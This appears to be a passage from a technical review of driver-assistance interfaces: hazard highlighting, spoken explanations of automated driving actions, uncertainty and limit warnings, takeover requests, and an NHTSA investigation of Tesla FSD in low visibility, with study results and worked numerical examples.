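Drivers responded about 800 milliseconds sooner on every later stretch than on the first, but the effect was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The first stretch was unmarked for everyone, and drivers were also faster on later unmarked stretches, so practice may explain the improvement. Making 15% of the marks wrong or leaving 15% out made no measurable difference. However, the false marks appeared only where the roadside was empty, so unlike Wolfe's rings, they never drew a driver's attention away from a real hazard.

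Wolfe and colleagues describe a companion study by Schall and colleagues in which marks helped older drivers avoid hazards somewhat better. Fu and colleagues report a clearer effect on behaviour. In a simulator experiment with drivers aged 18 to 30 and 65 to 75, their display significantly reduced collisions caused by events such as a vehicle suddenly slowing down. Colley, Bräuner and colleagues, in *Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition on Trust and Cognitive Load*, summarise an outdoor test of a virtual shadow on the road that showed where a pedestrian was about to walk. Both the shadow and the word "BRAKE" made drivers stop further away, but the word also made them brake unnecessarily hard.

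### Drivers who supervise automation

In all of these driving tests, people were either driving or judging hazards themselves. A Level 2 driver has a different job, because the car already responds to most hazards it detects. If the highlights use the same detector as the driving software, they won't mark a pedestrian the car fails to detect.

Suppose the detector finds 990 of 1,000 hazards and the car handles all 990 correctly. By Wolfe's figures, marking them would help a person driving manually locate about 10 more hazards, but it would not help a driver supervising the car. If something else is marked when each of the other 10 hazards appears, the marks would cause the supervisor to miss about 1.1 more of them. The marks would help the supervisor as often as they harmed only if the car mishandled about 100 of the 990 detected hazards. A separate sensor for the highlights, such as a thermal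 camera, would improve this balance if it found pedestrians that the car's detector missed.

Goodge, Pollick and Brewster studied people who do something else while the car drives in *Can You Hazard a Guess?*. According to The Engineer's *Glasgow trial explores AR cues for autonomous road safety*, participants watched 40 clips of real roads that stopped just before a possible hazard developed, then chose one of four predictions of what would happen next. Doing another task, whether on a tablet or in an augmented-reality headset, made their predictions worse. When the headset also drew attention to potential hazards, participants became more aware of the road and did better at the other task. These results are about understanding, in particular the projection part of situation awareness. They don't show whether people would stop a car that was about to make a mistake. Drivers who find they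 can do both tasks at once might also spend more time on the other one.

In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and looked for camouflaged targets, a task similar to that of a remote assistant searching a video feed. Rusch and colleagues report that marks improved the participants' accuracy when the target was hard to see.

### Ways to reduce the cost

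Designers could mark only hazards that are hard to see. Fewer marks would then compete for attention, and they would appear where they help most. Rusch and colleagues provide some indirect support for this, finding that after the first stretch, marks helped drivers detect more pedestrians and warning signs but not more vehicles, which most drivers could see before the mark appeared. None of the experiments compared selective marking with marking every hazard. A selective system would also have to estimate what a person can see, and drivers might assume that anything without a mark is safe.

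Researchers have tested graded marks, which grow stronger as the hazard gets closer. *Attraction without distraction* (2010), a pilot study by Rusch and colleagues with six young drivers, compared solid marks with ones that gradually closed around the object. They report that the solid marks slowed drivers down by covering the objects they were meant to identify, while the graded ones did not seem to. Similarly, Yeh and colleagues found that participants identified tanks and soldiers as friend or foe more accurately when the symbol stayed at a fixed place on the display than when it lay over the object. Neither comparison tested whether the design reduced tunnelling.

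In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) played three short beeps during clips of road hazards. The beeps did not indicate a location, so they could not direct participants to the wrong object. When the beeps started at the same moment as the hazard, participants located it an average of 289 milliseconds after it began. When the beeps started half a second earlier, the average fell to 77 milliseconds. Accuracy stayed above 90%, although the earliest beeps reduced it by about 3 percentage points. Every clip in this experiment contained a hazard, so participants had no reason to doubt the beeps. In addition, a real car often cannot tell half a second in advance that a hazard is about to develop.

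Removing a mark once the driver has looked at it would free attention for the rest of the road, but none of these experiments tested this. Wolfe's rings disappeared after a sixth of a second, yet misplaced ones still misled people, so a short display time alone doesn't solve the problem. The car would also need to track the driver's gaze, and because a driver can look straight at a pedestrian without noticing her, the car could remove a mark the driver still needed.

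## Explanations given in words during the drive

An *explanatory alert* is a short message, spoken or written during the drive, about what the car is doing or why. It can show the driver whether the car is going to brake for a pedestrian, whereas a hazard highlight can only direct the driver's eyes to the pedestrian. The stated reason may be wrong, however, and a wrong reason may sound as convincing as the right one.

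### From a planned stop to a sentence

To produce an alert, the software needs a trigger, a cause to name, a sentence, a moment to deliver it and a channel. Suppose a car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian has stepped out, the light is red and the van in front is slowing down. The trigger might be the planner switching from "follow lane" to "stop". The software then has to choose one of the three possible causes, because listing them all would take too long. It puts that cause into words, such as "Stopping for pedestrian", and delivers the message through a loudspeaker, a screen or both.

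Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, built an explainer of this kind for the driving simulator CARLA. It uses a decision tree, trained on annotated driving data, that predicts the car's next action through a series of tests on the objects around the car. If the prediction matches what the car does, the software scores how important each test was to the prediction. It then merges the tests that score above a set threshold and uses them to fill in a template, producing sentences like "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane".

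When the tree predicts the wrong action, the software switches to fixed rules that decide which object to mention. These rules use the simulator's record of every object in the scene. A real car has no such record, so its rules would have to rely on detections that may be wrong.

The advantage of this approach is that engineers can inspect it. If the car's explanation cites a traffic light for a stop that a cyclist caused, they can find the test or rule that picked the light. However, the software can only produce sentences for which somebody has written a template. The tree also only predicts the car's actions and doesn't drive the car. In the example at the crossing, the tree might predict "stop" because of the red light while the driving software stopped for the pedestrian. The check would pass because the actions match, but the user would hear the wrong reason.

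### Fluent sentences and real causes

A language model can write the sentence without a template, so it could explain that the car is waiting for a delivery driver to close the doors of a van. It takes in camera images or a description of the scene and builds a sentence by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. But the most likely sentence for a scene may not give the reason the car acted. A pedestrian at a crossing makes "Stopping for pedestrian" a likely sentence, whatever the driving model responded to. Such a sentence is a *rationalisation*, a plausible reason produced independently of the real cause.

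In an early system, described in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Jinkyu Kim, John Canny and colleagues trained one network to drive and another to write explanations. They pushed the second network to attend to the same parts of the image as the first, which makes its explanations more likely to concern something the driving network used. However, as with the attention maps described earlier, a region can receive attention without affecting the driving. The training explanations came from people who watched dashcam videos and described what the driver was doing and why, so they had to guess the driver's reasons.

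Vision-language-action models have the same weakness, since their words and their driving commands may depend on different parts of the input.

Engineers can test a sentence much as they test a generated video, by editing the stated cause out of the recording. Suppose a model explains 100 stops with "Stopping for pedestrian", and a pedestrian is visible every time. A person comparing the sentences with the videos would probably accept all 100. But when the engineers edit out the pedestrian, the car still stops in 40 of the recordings. The pedestrian was not necessary for those 40 stops, but the sentence may still be partly true, since the pedestrian and a red light might each have been enough to stop the car. To check, the engineers put the pedestrian back and turn the light green. If the car now drives on, it was not stopping for the pedestrian, and the sentence was false.

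Some models write a reason before planning the car's path. Engineers can test these models by replacing the reason with a different one, such as "The road is clear", and checking whether the plan changes. If it doesn't, the written reason had little or no influence on the plan. The original reason could still be correct by coincidence, so this test complements the first one.

A faithful explanation can also be wrong about the street. If the detector mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist and the car stops, "Stopping for cyclist" accurately reports what caused the stop. The user sees a pedestrian but can't tell whether the car misidentified the pedestrian or the software generated a false reason for the stop. The difference affects how much less the user should trust the car, because only misidentification could affect the driving.

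### "How" and "why" messages

Most experiments with users avoid these problems by having researchers write or edit the messages. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested three messages with 64 students in a driving simulator. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically when an obstacle such as debris or a jaywalker appeared. Before the car braked, one group heard a voice say "Car is braking", which the researchers call a "how" message. A second group heard the "why" message "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

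The researchers recorded six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. The messages significantly affected only one, the number of times the car ran over the edge of the road. Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" ran over it an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 for those who heard the combined message. "Obstacle ahead" on its own made no difference compared with silence. Koo and colleagues nevertheless recommend it for situations that are not critical to safety, because drivers liked it best. Drivers who heard the combined message drove most safely but had the most negative feelings, a mixture of anxiety, annoyance and frustration.

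The researchers would have chosen a different message than the driving data suggest if they had asked only about feelings. But the driving data are limited. Each group had only 16 people, and the reported p < 0.01 may not meet the threshold of about 0.008 that a strict correction for testing six measures would require.

It is also unclear why "Car is braking" made people steer worse. Koo and colleagues suggest that the message made drivers feel the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which the car did not control. That would be misuse, because drivers would be relying too much on the car. The researchers also suggest that drivers were left wondering why the car was braking. If drivers drifted because they were looking for the obstacle, they were distracted, and telling them the reason for braking would help. The experiment did not track where drivers looked, so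 it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Longer messages also take longer to hear. At 150 words per minute, the seven-word combined message takes 2.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 39 metres. "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds, or 11 metres. In an emergency, a car that braked only after the longer message ended could hit the obstacle.

### Before the action, after it, or with permission

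In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) compared explanations given at different times. In a simulator at the University of Michigan, 32 people each experienced four versions of a highly automated car: one explained its action beforehand, one explained it afterwards, one gave no explanation, and one asked the driver to approve the action. The situations included an approaching police vehicle, a vehicle stopped on the shoulder and a swerving vehicle, according to the University of Michigan Robotics Institute's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*

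Explanations increased trust only when they came before the action, and participants also preferred this version to the other three. Explanations given afterwards had little effect. None of the versions significantly changed anxiety or mental workload, although the researchers had expected more information to reduce both. Participants considered the car that asked for permission less intelligent, perhaps because it seemed unable to decide by itself.

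All of these results come from questionnaires, so they show which car people trusted and preferred but not whether anyone relied on it more appropriately. A request for permission might make people check the road before they answer, which could reduce misuse even though it makes the car seem less capable. People might equally get used to pressing "yes" without checking. Explaining an action afterwards can also have a benefit that trust ratings don't measure. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) cites a study in which explaining a takeover request afterwards improved people's understanding of the system without lowering their trust.

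A car can explain an action in advance only if it can predict that action. The World Economic Forum (2019) notes in its report on the Michigan study that such explanations will depend on better information about the road. A lane change for a closed lane may be predictable 20 seconds ahead, but a child running out from behind a van is not. The stops that most need an explanation may therefore be the ones the car can explain only afterwards.

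### How much to explain

Avetisyan and colleagues varied the amount of information in explanations in an online survey of 340 people. Each person watched six short videos in which an automated car did something unexpected, such as stopping abruptly before a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus. For this scene, the shortest explanation was "Running pedestrian detected". A longer one added that the pedestrian intended to cross the street, and the longest also gave a 90% risk of hitting a pedestrian. The three versions correspond to perception, comprehension and projection, the three levels of situation awareness. Some participants read the explanation, others read and heard it, and a control group got none.

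The researchers measured situation awareness with SAGAT, pausing each video to ask three questions. All three explanations produced significantly better scores than no explanation, but they did not differ significantly from one another. People who both read and heard the explanation scored slightly better than those who only read it (p = 0.040). However, the explanations may have revealed some of the answers. In a sample question, participants had to name the road user in front of the car, and the correct answer was "pedestrian". Someone who had just read that the car had detected a pedestrian could answer correctly without noticing her.

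The middle version produced significantly higher trust than either of the other two or no explanation. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that the longest version contained redundant information. But a 90% risk of hitting someone is also alarming to read about, so people may have trusted the car less because of the explanation's content rather than its length. The middle version also led to higher workload ratings than the shortest version or no explanation. People were more satisfied with the longest explanation when they heard it as well as read it.

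Other results also depend on what the added words are about. *The Impact of Explanation Detail in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* describes a video study in which more detailed explanations generally improved user experience and confidence in the system. In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of more detail levelled off. They showed three six-minute videos of an automated ride to 35 people, 12 of whom had a visual impairment. The first version gave only safety information. The second added what the car was doing and how the journey was going, such as that a closed road would delay arrival by one minute. The third also described sights along the way and the surroundings at the destination.

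Average trust rose from 3.10 out of 5 with the least information to 3.97 with the middle amount, and was 3.94 with the most. Participants rated their own understanding significantly higher with the most information than with the least. Colley and colleagues caution that the questionnaire they used tends to produce higher scores when people simply receive more information. The safety notifications they list were sounds, while the route updates were spoken sentences, so the increase in trust may come from speech rather than the amount of information.

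Visually impaired participants gained more in perceived practical quality from the middle version than sighted ones did, but their ratings fell again with the third version. They also disagreed more about whether the information was reasonable. One blind participant wanted to know the car's speed and how much of the journey remained, while another visually impaired participant wanted to switch off the sightseeing information. Blind passengers usually can't check a message such as "Stopping for pedestrian" by looking up, as sighted passengers can, so they might not notice a false one, though the study did not include any false messages.

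### When to stay silent

A car that explains everything interrupts people who are reading or watching a film. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When 2Talk*, put 41 people in the passenger seat of a driverless car in virtual reality. Under one policy, the car announced every event immediately. Under the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing. The researchers made these choices beforehand rather than having software make them during the drive.

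The table gives average ratings out of 7. The first number in each pair is for the policy that always spoke and the second for the selective one.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective policy | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
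| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with pauses | Immediate | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with pauses | Delayed | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Video on phone | Delayed | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Video on phone | Silent | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

Delaying a message made it less of an interruption without significantly reducing its usefulness. Silence also reduced interruption but was significantly less useful in all three cases, including the pedestrian crossing, where passengers were already watching the road. Overall trust was nearly the same under both policies (4.95 and 4.96).

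For the emergency vehicle, both policies played the same message at the same moment, yet passengers found it significantly more interrupting under the selective policy. They may have noticed it more because the car was otherwise quiet. Differences of about half a point elsewhere in the table could have similar causes, but most of the differences in interruption are much larger.

Average trust ratings were identical for the two policies, but individual passengers differed. People who already trusted automated vehicles tended to rate the selective policy higher on trust than the one with more messages, and those with less initial trust tended to do the opposite (r = 0.72). Some passengers were happy not to hear about things they could see through the windscreen. Others used the messages as confirmation, and one wrote that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event".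 Similarly, a participant in the study by Colley and colleagues feared that the car had missed a pedestrian whenever the sound did not come promptly, because it usually announced them.

That worry is reasonable if the car normally announces everything it detects. Suppose it detects 99% of pedestrians. If it announces every detection, silence at a crossing with a pedestrian always means the car has missed her, and a supervising driver should get ready to brake. If it announces only 30% of its detections, it will stay silent for about 703 of 1,000 pedestrians, only 10 of whom it has missed. Silence then means a missed pedestrian in about 1.4% of cases, which makes it almost useless as a warning. This matters little to a passenger who has no controls, but a Level 2 driver loses a clue to the errors they are there to catch. Hamid and colleagues did not test selective speech with drivers.

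### Messages that reveal perception errors

Spoken explanations may reveal the car's mistakes. Omeiza and colleagues had 39 people take three automated rides of about four minutes each in virtual reality. On one ride, the explanations were vague, and the car called every pedestrian a "road user" and every bicycle, motorbike and car a "vehicle". The explanations on the other two rides were specific. On one of these, 1 of the 22 explanations was wrong, because the car called another car a van. On the other, 12 of 24 were wrong, such as when the car described a pedestrian as a cyclist or a green traffic light as switched off. The researchers inserted these errors into the messages, and the car drove correctly throughout.

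| Average | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take control (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses when confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

People were significantly more anxious and pressed the button significantly more often on the ride with many errors than on either of the other rides. A single error had no such effect. The wish to take control differed significantly only between the vague ride and the ride with many errors. According to the paper's summary, vague explanations made people feel less safe than specific ones with few errors, but the averages (4.89 and 4.93) did not differ significantly.

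The researchers expected vague explanations to make people feel safer by hiding the car's mistakes, and some participants' comments fit this idea. One felt that the car had "a better understanding" when it used general words, because these were always correct. But "road user" is correct for a pedestrian even if the car cannot tell her from a cyclist, so a vague message can be true and still lead people to overestimate the car.

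### Wrong explanations with identical driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied how wrong explanations affect people's willingness to rely on a car. In an online study, 232 people watched simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds. Each person saw nine situations three times, with identical driving but a different explanation each time. When the car slowed for a pedestrian, for example, the correct version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". The second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, replacing the pedestrian with a cyclist. The third kept the wrong reason and also gave the wrong action, merging right.

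| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rely on the car in this situation | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Comfort with relying on it (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |

All of these differences were significant (p < 0.001). Participants had less confidence in the car's driving when the explanation was wrong, even though the driving was the same and always correct. Afterwards, they rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important to their decisions than the car's driving ability.

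The reliance figures come from asking people whether they would let the car drive or take control themselves, so they measure stated choices rather than behaviour. Seeing the same drive three times with different explanations also made the errors easy to spot and may have encouraged people to give different answers. A driver who hears an explanation only once, while doing something else, might not notice that it is wrong. Kaufman and colleagues mention earlier research outside driving in which non-experts tended to believe a system even when its explanations were wrong. If drivers do the same, a wrong explanation could cause misuse instead of reducing reliance.

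People were also less satisfied and had less confidence in the driving when the wrongly announced action would have caused a crash if carried out than when it would have been harmless. General trust in automated vehicles did not change significantly during the study, but people felt they understood less well why such vehicles make their decisions.

### Whether anxiety is a cost or a correction

The results of both studies can be read in two ways. The car drove faultlessly, yet some people became anxious or wanted to take over. If wrong explanations lead people to reject a safe car, the result is disuse. But a car that misidentifies half of the road users around it probably does not warrant much trust, even after four minutes without an accident. Cyclists and pedestrians move differently, and confusing them could lead to a bad prediction on another day. The anxiety may therefore be a sign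 that people's trust is moving closer to the level the car warrants.

Whether a wrong explanation should reduce trust in the car's driving depends on how the explanations and the driving are related. Suppose a car handles 10 of 1,000 events badly. If its explanations are wrong in 5 of those 10 events and in 50 of the other 990, a wrong explanation raises the chance that the car is handling the event badly from 1% to 5/55, or about 9%. A supervising driver would be right to watch more closely. But if a separate language model writes the explanations and its mistakes are unrelated to the driving, the chance stays at 1%, and losing trust in the driving would be a mistake. Participants could not know which kind of car they were in. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the explanation system and the driving system so that people can tell explanation errors from driving errors,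 but this would help only if the two systems were independent.

Trust can also fall without becoming better calibrated. A driver who becomes equally nervous about everything is no better at telling when the car needs help. People reacted more strongly to announcements that would have meant a crash, which is a small sign that they consider what an error means. Neither study could test this properly, because the car never drove badly. A proper test would include some perception errors that lead to dangerous driving and others that don't, and record whether people intervene mainly in the dangerous cases.

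The user's role matters too. One participant in the study by Omeiza and colleagues wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to make sure that the car was making the right decisions. For a passenger in a Level 4 car, who can't take over, this makes the ride less pleasant and no safer. A Level 2 driver, however, is supposed to watch the road this way. Replacing "cyclist" with "road user" to keep this driver calm would remove a reason to pay attention, while the detector would still make the same mistakes.

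## Warnings that the system is near its limits

Designers add limit warnings to make drivers more watchful when the car's sensing or decisions are becoming unreliable. A warning helps only if it leaves the driver enough time to act and the driver has not already learned from false alarms to ignore it.

### From sensor reading to driver response

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 100 km/h in fog towards a lorry that has broken down in its lane. The software gives each camera image a quality score from 0 to 1, based on how sharply edges stand out. As the fog thickens, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The software sounds a chime when the score stays below 0.5 for one second, so that a splash of water doesn't trigger it. The driver hears the chime, looks up, recognises the danger and brakes.

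A warning that the system is near its limits has to leave the driver enough distance to react and brake. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) cites a review by Eriksson and Stanton of 25 studies of urgent takeovers, in which drivers took an average of 2.96 seconds to react. At 100 km/h, a car covers 82 metres in that time and needs about another 55 metres to stop under hard braking. If there is a stopped lorry ahead in fog, the warning chime has to sound at least 137 metres before it. If the software needs one second to recognise the fog and another to confirm it, the process has to begin 193 metres away. When visibility is 150 metres, neither the camera nor the driver can see the lorry from there, so the system has to issue the warning in response to the fog, before the lorry is visible.

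Besides image quality, the software can use its confidence in what it has detected, a disagreement between two sensors, or the car's position relative to the conditions it was built for. Position gives the most notice. For a car that can drive itself only on motorways, the map shows when the exit is 2 kilometres ahead, which gives over a minute's notice, while low sun after a bend may give almost none.

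### Why a confident error gives no warning

Many networks calculate confidence by comparing the classes they know. The network gives each class i a raw score zᵢ and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A network can respond weakly to everything in an unfamiliar image and still have high confidence in one class, because confidence depends only on the differences between the class scores. Scores of 5 for "open road", 1 for "vehicle" and 0 for "pedestrian" give 98% confidence in "open road", and so do scores of 1, −3 and −4. If a pale lorry blends into a bright sky and the network classifies it as open road with 98% confidence, a warning set to trigger below 50% will not go off. A detector that misses the lorry produces no box for it, so there is no confidence score to check.

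Developers can adjust the network's confidence scores to match how often it is right, but this does not remove confident errors. Among 10,000 detections with an accurate confidence score of 99%, about 100 are wrong, and none of them triggers the warning. Scores that are accurate in clear weather may also be far too high in fog.

The vehicle can also warn the driver when several trained networks disagree, or when a separate classifier detects poor visibility. However, networks trained on the same recordings may make the same mistake, and a visibility classifier can be wrong even when its confidence is high. A different kind of sensor, such as radar, is more likely to reveal a camera's error in fog because the two fail under different conditions.

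### Choosing the threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions about whether to warn, distinguishes four outcomes. When the system is near its limit, a warning is a *hit* and silence is a *miss*. When it is not, a warning is a *false alarm* and silence is correct. Because the same measure separates good conditions from bad, setting the threshold to reduce misses increases false alarms.

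In the following example, each interval lasts 10 seconds, and the system reaches a limit in 1 of every 1,000 intervals. The table covers 100,000 intervals, or about 278 hours of driving.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Hits (of 100 limits) | 95 | 80 |
| Misses | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms (in 99,900 normal intervals) | 999 | 100 |
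| Share of warnings that are true | 95 / 1,094 = 9% | 80 / 180 = 44% |
| False alarms per hour | 3.6 | 0.36 |

Most warnings from the sensitive setting are false, as with any alarm for a rare hazard. The strict setting gives far more believable warnings but misses a fifth of the cases in which the system reaches a limit.

The best threshold depends on how rare limits are and how much each kind of error costs. If p is the share of intervals with a limit, the software should warn the driver when a reading x satisfies

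P(x | limit) / P(x | normal) > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The left side is how much more likely the reading is at a limit than in normal driving. With p = 0.001, the first factor on the right is 999. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should warn the driver when the reading is at least ten times as likely at a limit as in normal driving. If limits were half as common, the reading would have to be 20 times as likely.

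In the table, the sensitive setting avoids 15 misses but adds 899 false alarms. It is therefore better if a miss is more than about 60 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss can kill someone, while a false alarm is only a chime, but most misses do not end in a crash. If one in 1,000 does, and a crash is a million times as bad as a needless chime, then a miss is on average 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

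The two settings could belong to the same detector. If its readings follow bell curves of equal width in normal driving and at limits, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a share into standard deviations. This gives 1.64 + 2.33 = 3.97 for the sensitive setting and 0.84 + 3.09 = 3.93 for the strict one. The difference between the settings is therefore almost entirely in the threshold. To reduce misses and false alarms together, engineers need a better measure, such as one from an additional sensor.

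For this detector, a cost ratio of 1,000 would put the best threshold at about 98% hits and 2.4% false alarms. The driver would then hear almost nine false alarms an hour, and only about one warning in 25 would be true. Few people would keep responding to such a system. The formula fails here because it assigns every false alarm the same fixed cost, although each one may make the driver less likely to act on the next warning. If drivers act on 95% of warnings from the strict setting, they respond to 76 of the 100 limits. To respond to as many with the sensitive setting, they would have to act on 80% of its warnings, even though 91% of those are false.

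### Compliance and reliance on silence

The human factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways of using a warning system. *Compliance* means acting on a warning. *Reliance on silence* means assuming all is well when there is no warning. A driver who no longer looks up when a warning chime sounds has low compliance, while one who reads messages until it sounds relies heavily on silence. Either can lead to misuse, because the car may keep driving in conditions it cannot handle, with nobody ready to step in.

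*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested whether false alarms reduce compliance with alerts and misses reduce reliance on silence. In the experiment, 32 students performed a tracking task while an automated aid watched for system failures. An aid that tended to miss failures appeared to affect only reliance, while one that tended to raise false alarms affected both reliance and compliance and hurt overall performance more. Similarly, Monfort found that false marks on harmless houses did more harm than missing marks on tanks. Neither task involved driving, where a single miss can be fatal.

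Drivers notice most false alarms, because they look up and see a clear road, but they may never notice a miss unless something goes wrong. In the table, silence is wrong about once in 19,800 intervals with the sensitive setting and once in 5,000 with the strict one. With either setting, a driver could rely on silence for many hours before finding out that it is unsafe.

For this reason, a better warning system may not make driving safer. Suppose drivers act on every warning. With the strict setting, they also watch the road and notice 16 of the 20 unannounced limits, so 4 go unhandled. If the sensitive setting leads them to stop watching, they miss all 5 of its unannounced limits, which is slightly worse. Attention reminders address this problem separately, by responding to the driver's behaviour rather than to the fog.

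### Continuous displays of uncertainty

A driver who hears a chime can't tell whether the reading is just past the threshold or far beyond it. A system could use both thresholds from the example, with a yellow symbol above the sensitive one and a red symbol above the strict one. Red would be right in 44% of cases, as before. Yellow would appear for 15 real limits and 899 normal intervals, so it would be right in only 1.6% of cases, which is still 16 times the rate of real limits in an average interval. Drivers could glance at the road when the symbol is yellow and prepare to brake when it is red.

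Continuous displays let users decide for themselves when to worry. Helldin and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs*, used seven bars in the instrument cluster to show how well the car could drive itself. Compared with drivers who didn't see the bars, those who did took over faster when they needed to, spent more time on other tasks, and trusted the car less.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision, so they had more room to avoid a crash. They also had better situation awareness and knew more about the automation's fallibility. They rated their trust higher, whereas Helldin's drivers rated theirs lower, although the displays improved behaviour in both experiments.

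In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze and colleagues used a driving simulator to test a display that showed several levels of uncertainty. It helped people calibrate their trust and understand the situation before it became critical, and their takeovers were safer. Eye tracking showed that they adjusted where they looked to the level of uncertainty. However, the display significantly increased workload and interfered with other tasks. A display that changes silently is useful only if people keep checking it, and each check takes their eyes off both the road and their other task.

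Helldin's drivers, by contrast, had more time for other tasks because of the bars. That suits a Level 3 driver, but a Level 2 driver who reads because the display shows seven bars is misusing the car.

In a simulator, researchers decide when the automation will fail, so they can lower the bars on the confidence display beforehand. A real car that has mistaken a lorry for open road might show seven bars until the impact, and a driver who had learned to look away at seven bars would be in more danger than one with no display. A fair test of cars or robots that show their confidence would include failures that the display does not predict and record whether people still catch them.

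### Takeover requests and advance notice

At Level 3, the driver may be doing something else when the takeover request arrives. The studies in Eriksson and Stanton's review gave drivers an average of 6.37 seconds to take control. Drivers took an average of 2.96 seconds to react, which left about 3.4 seconds to understand the scene and act. The times varied widely between studies, so many drivers would have less time.

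Drivers who take over quickly do not always take over well. Wiehr and colleagues describe an experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers had either 5 or 7 seconds to take over. Those with 5 seconds reacted and decided faster, but their takeovers were worse. Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 40 seconds to regain stable control.

The obvious remedy is to prepare the driver before the request to take over. Wiehr and colleagues, several of them at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), tested this in a simulator with 23 people aged 21 to 29. Participants played a number puzzle on a tablet while the car drove towards roadworks. Near the roadworks, another road user created a hazard, for example by steering erratically or carrying an unsecured load. Fifteen seconds before the roadworks, everyone heard a beep signalling that they had to take over.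 Each participant experienced four versions of the scenario.

| | 30 seconds before | 15 seconds before | Average rank (1 is best) | Time pressure (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | Nothing | Beep | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Advance notice | Spoken notice of the coming request | Beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Explanation | Nothing | Beep, then the reason | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Both | Spoken notice with the reason | Beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

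Participants clearly preferred the two versions with advance notice. Thirteen ranked the combined version first, and 16 ranked the beep alone last. But adding the reason to the advance notice made no significant difference to the ranking (p = .648). Eight people found that the combined version was too long or gave too much information.

Trust and total workload did not differ significantly between the versions. Time pressure did, and Wiehr and colleagues attribute the difference to the beep-only version. Their averages suggest a different reading, because time pressure was similar for the beep alone and both versions with an explanation, and much lower only for the plain advance notice. The time pressure result is tentative, since an overall test across all the questionnaire scales found no significant difference (p = .422).

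The explanations were also long. The paper's example has 35 words in English, which would take 14 seconds to say at 150 words per minute. In the version without advance notice, it would fill almost all of the 15 seconds that drivers had to take over. After the beep, one participant knew what to do, but "then I forgot because the explanation distracted me". A message such as "Roadworks, erratic car ahead" might have worked better.

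Wiehr and colleagues do not report how quickly or safely participants took over, so the study shows which version participants preferred but not whether any version reduced misuse. The researchers had planned for 48 participants before the pandemic closed the university. They also acknowledge that a car cannot predict 30 seconds in advance that someone nearby will run a red light.

### Tesla's visibility warnings

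The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which relies only on cameras, warns drivers properly when those cameras cannot see well. NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and replaced a preliminary evaluation that began in October 2024 with four reported crashes and, according to NHTSA, covered 2,410,002 vehicles by the time it closed.

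The analysis covers nine crashes, with one death and one injury listed in NHTSA's table. The agency says that in the crashes it reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, where the software did not detect the problem or did not give an alert in time. In each of these further crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so a warning would have had to come from checking visibility itself.

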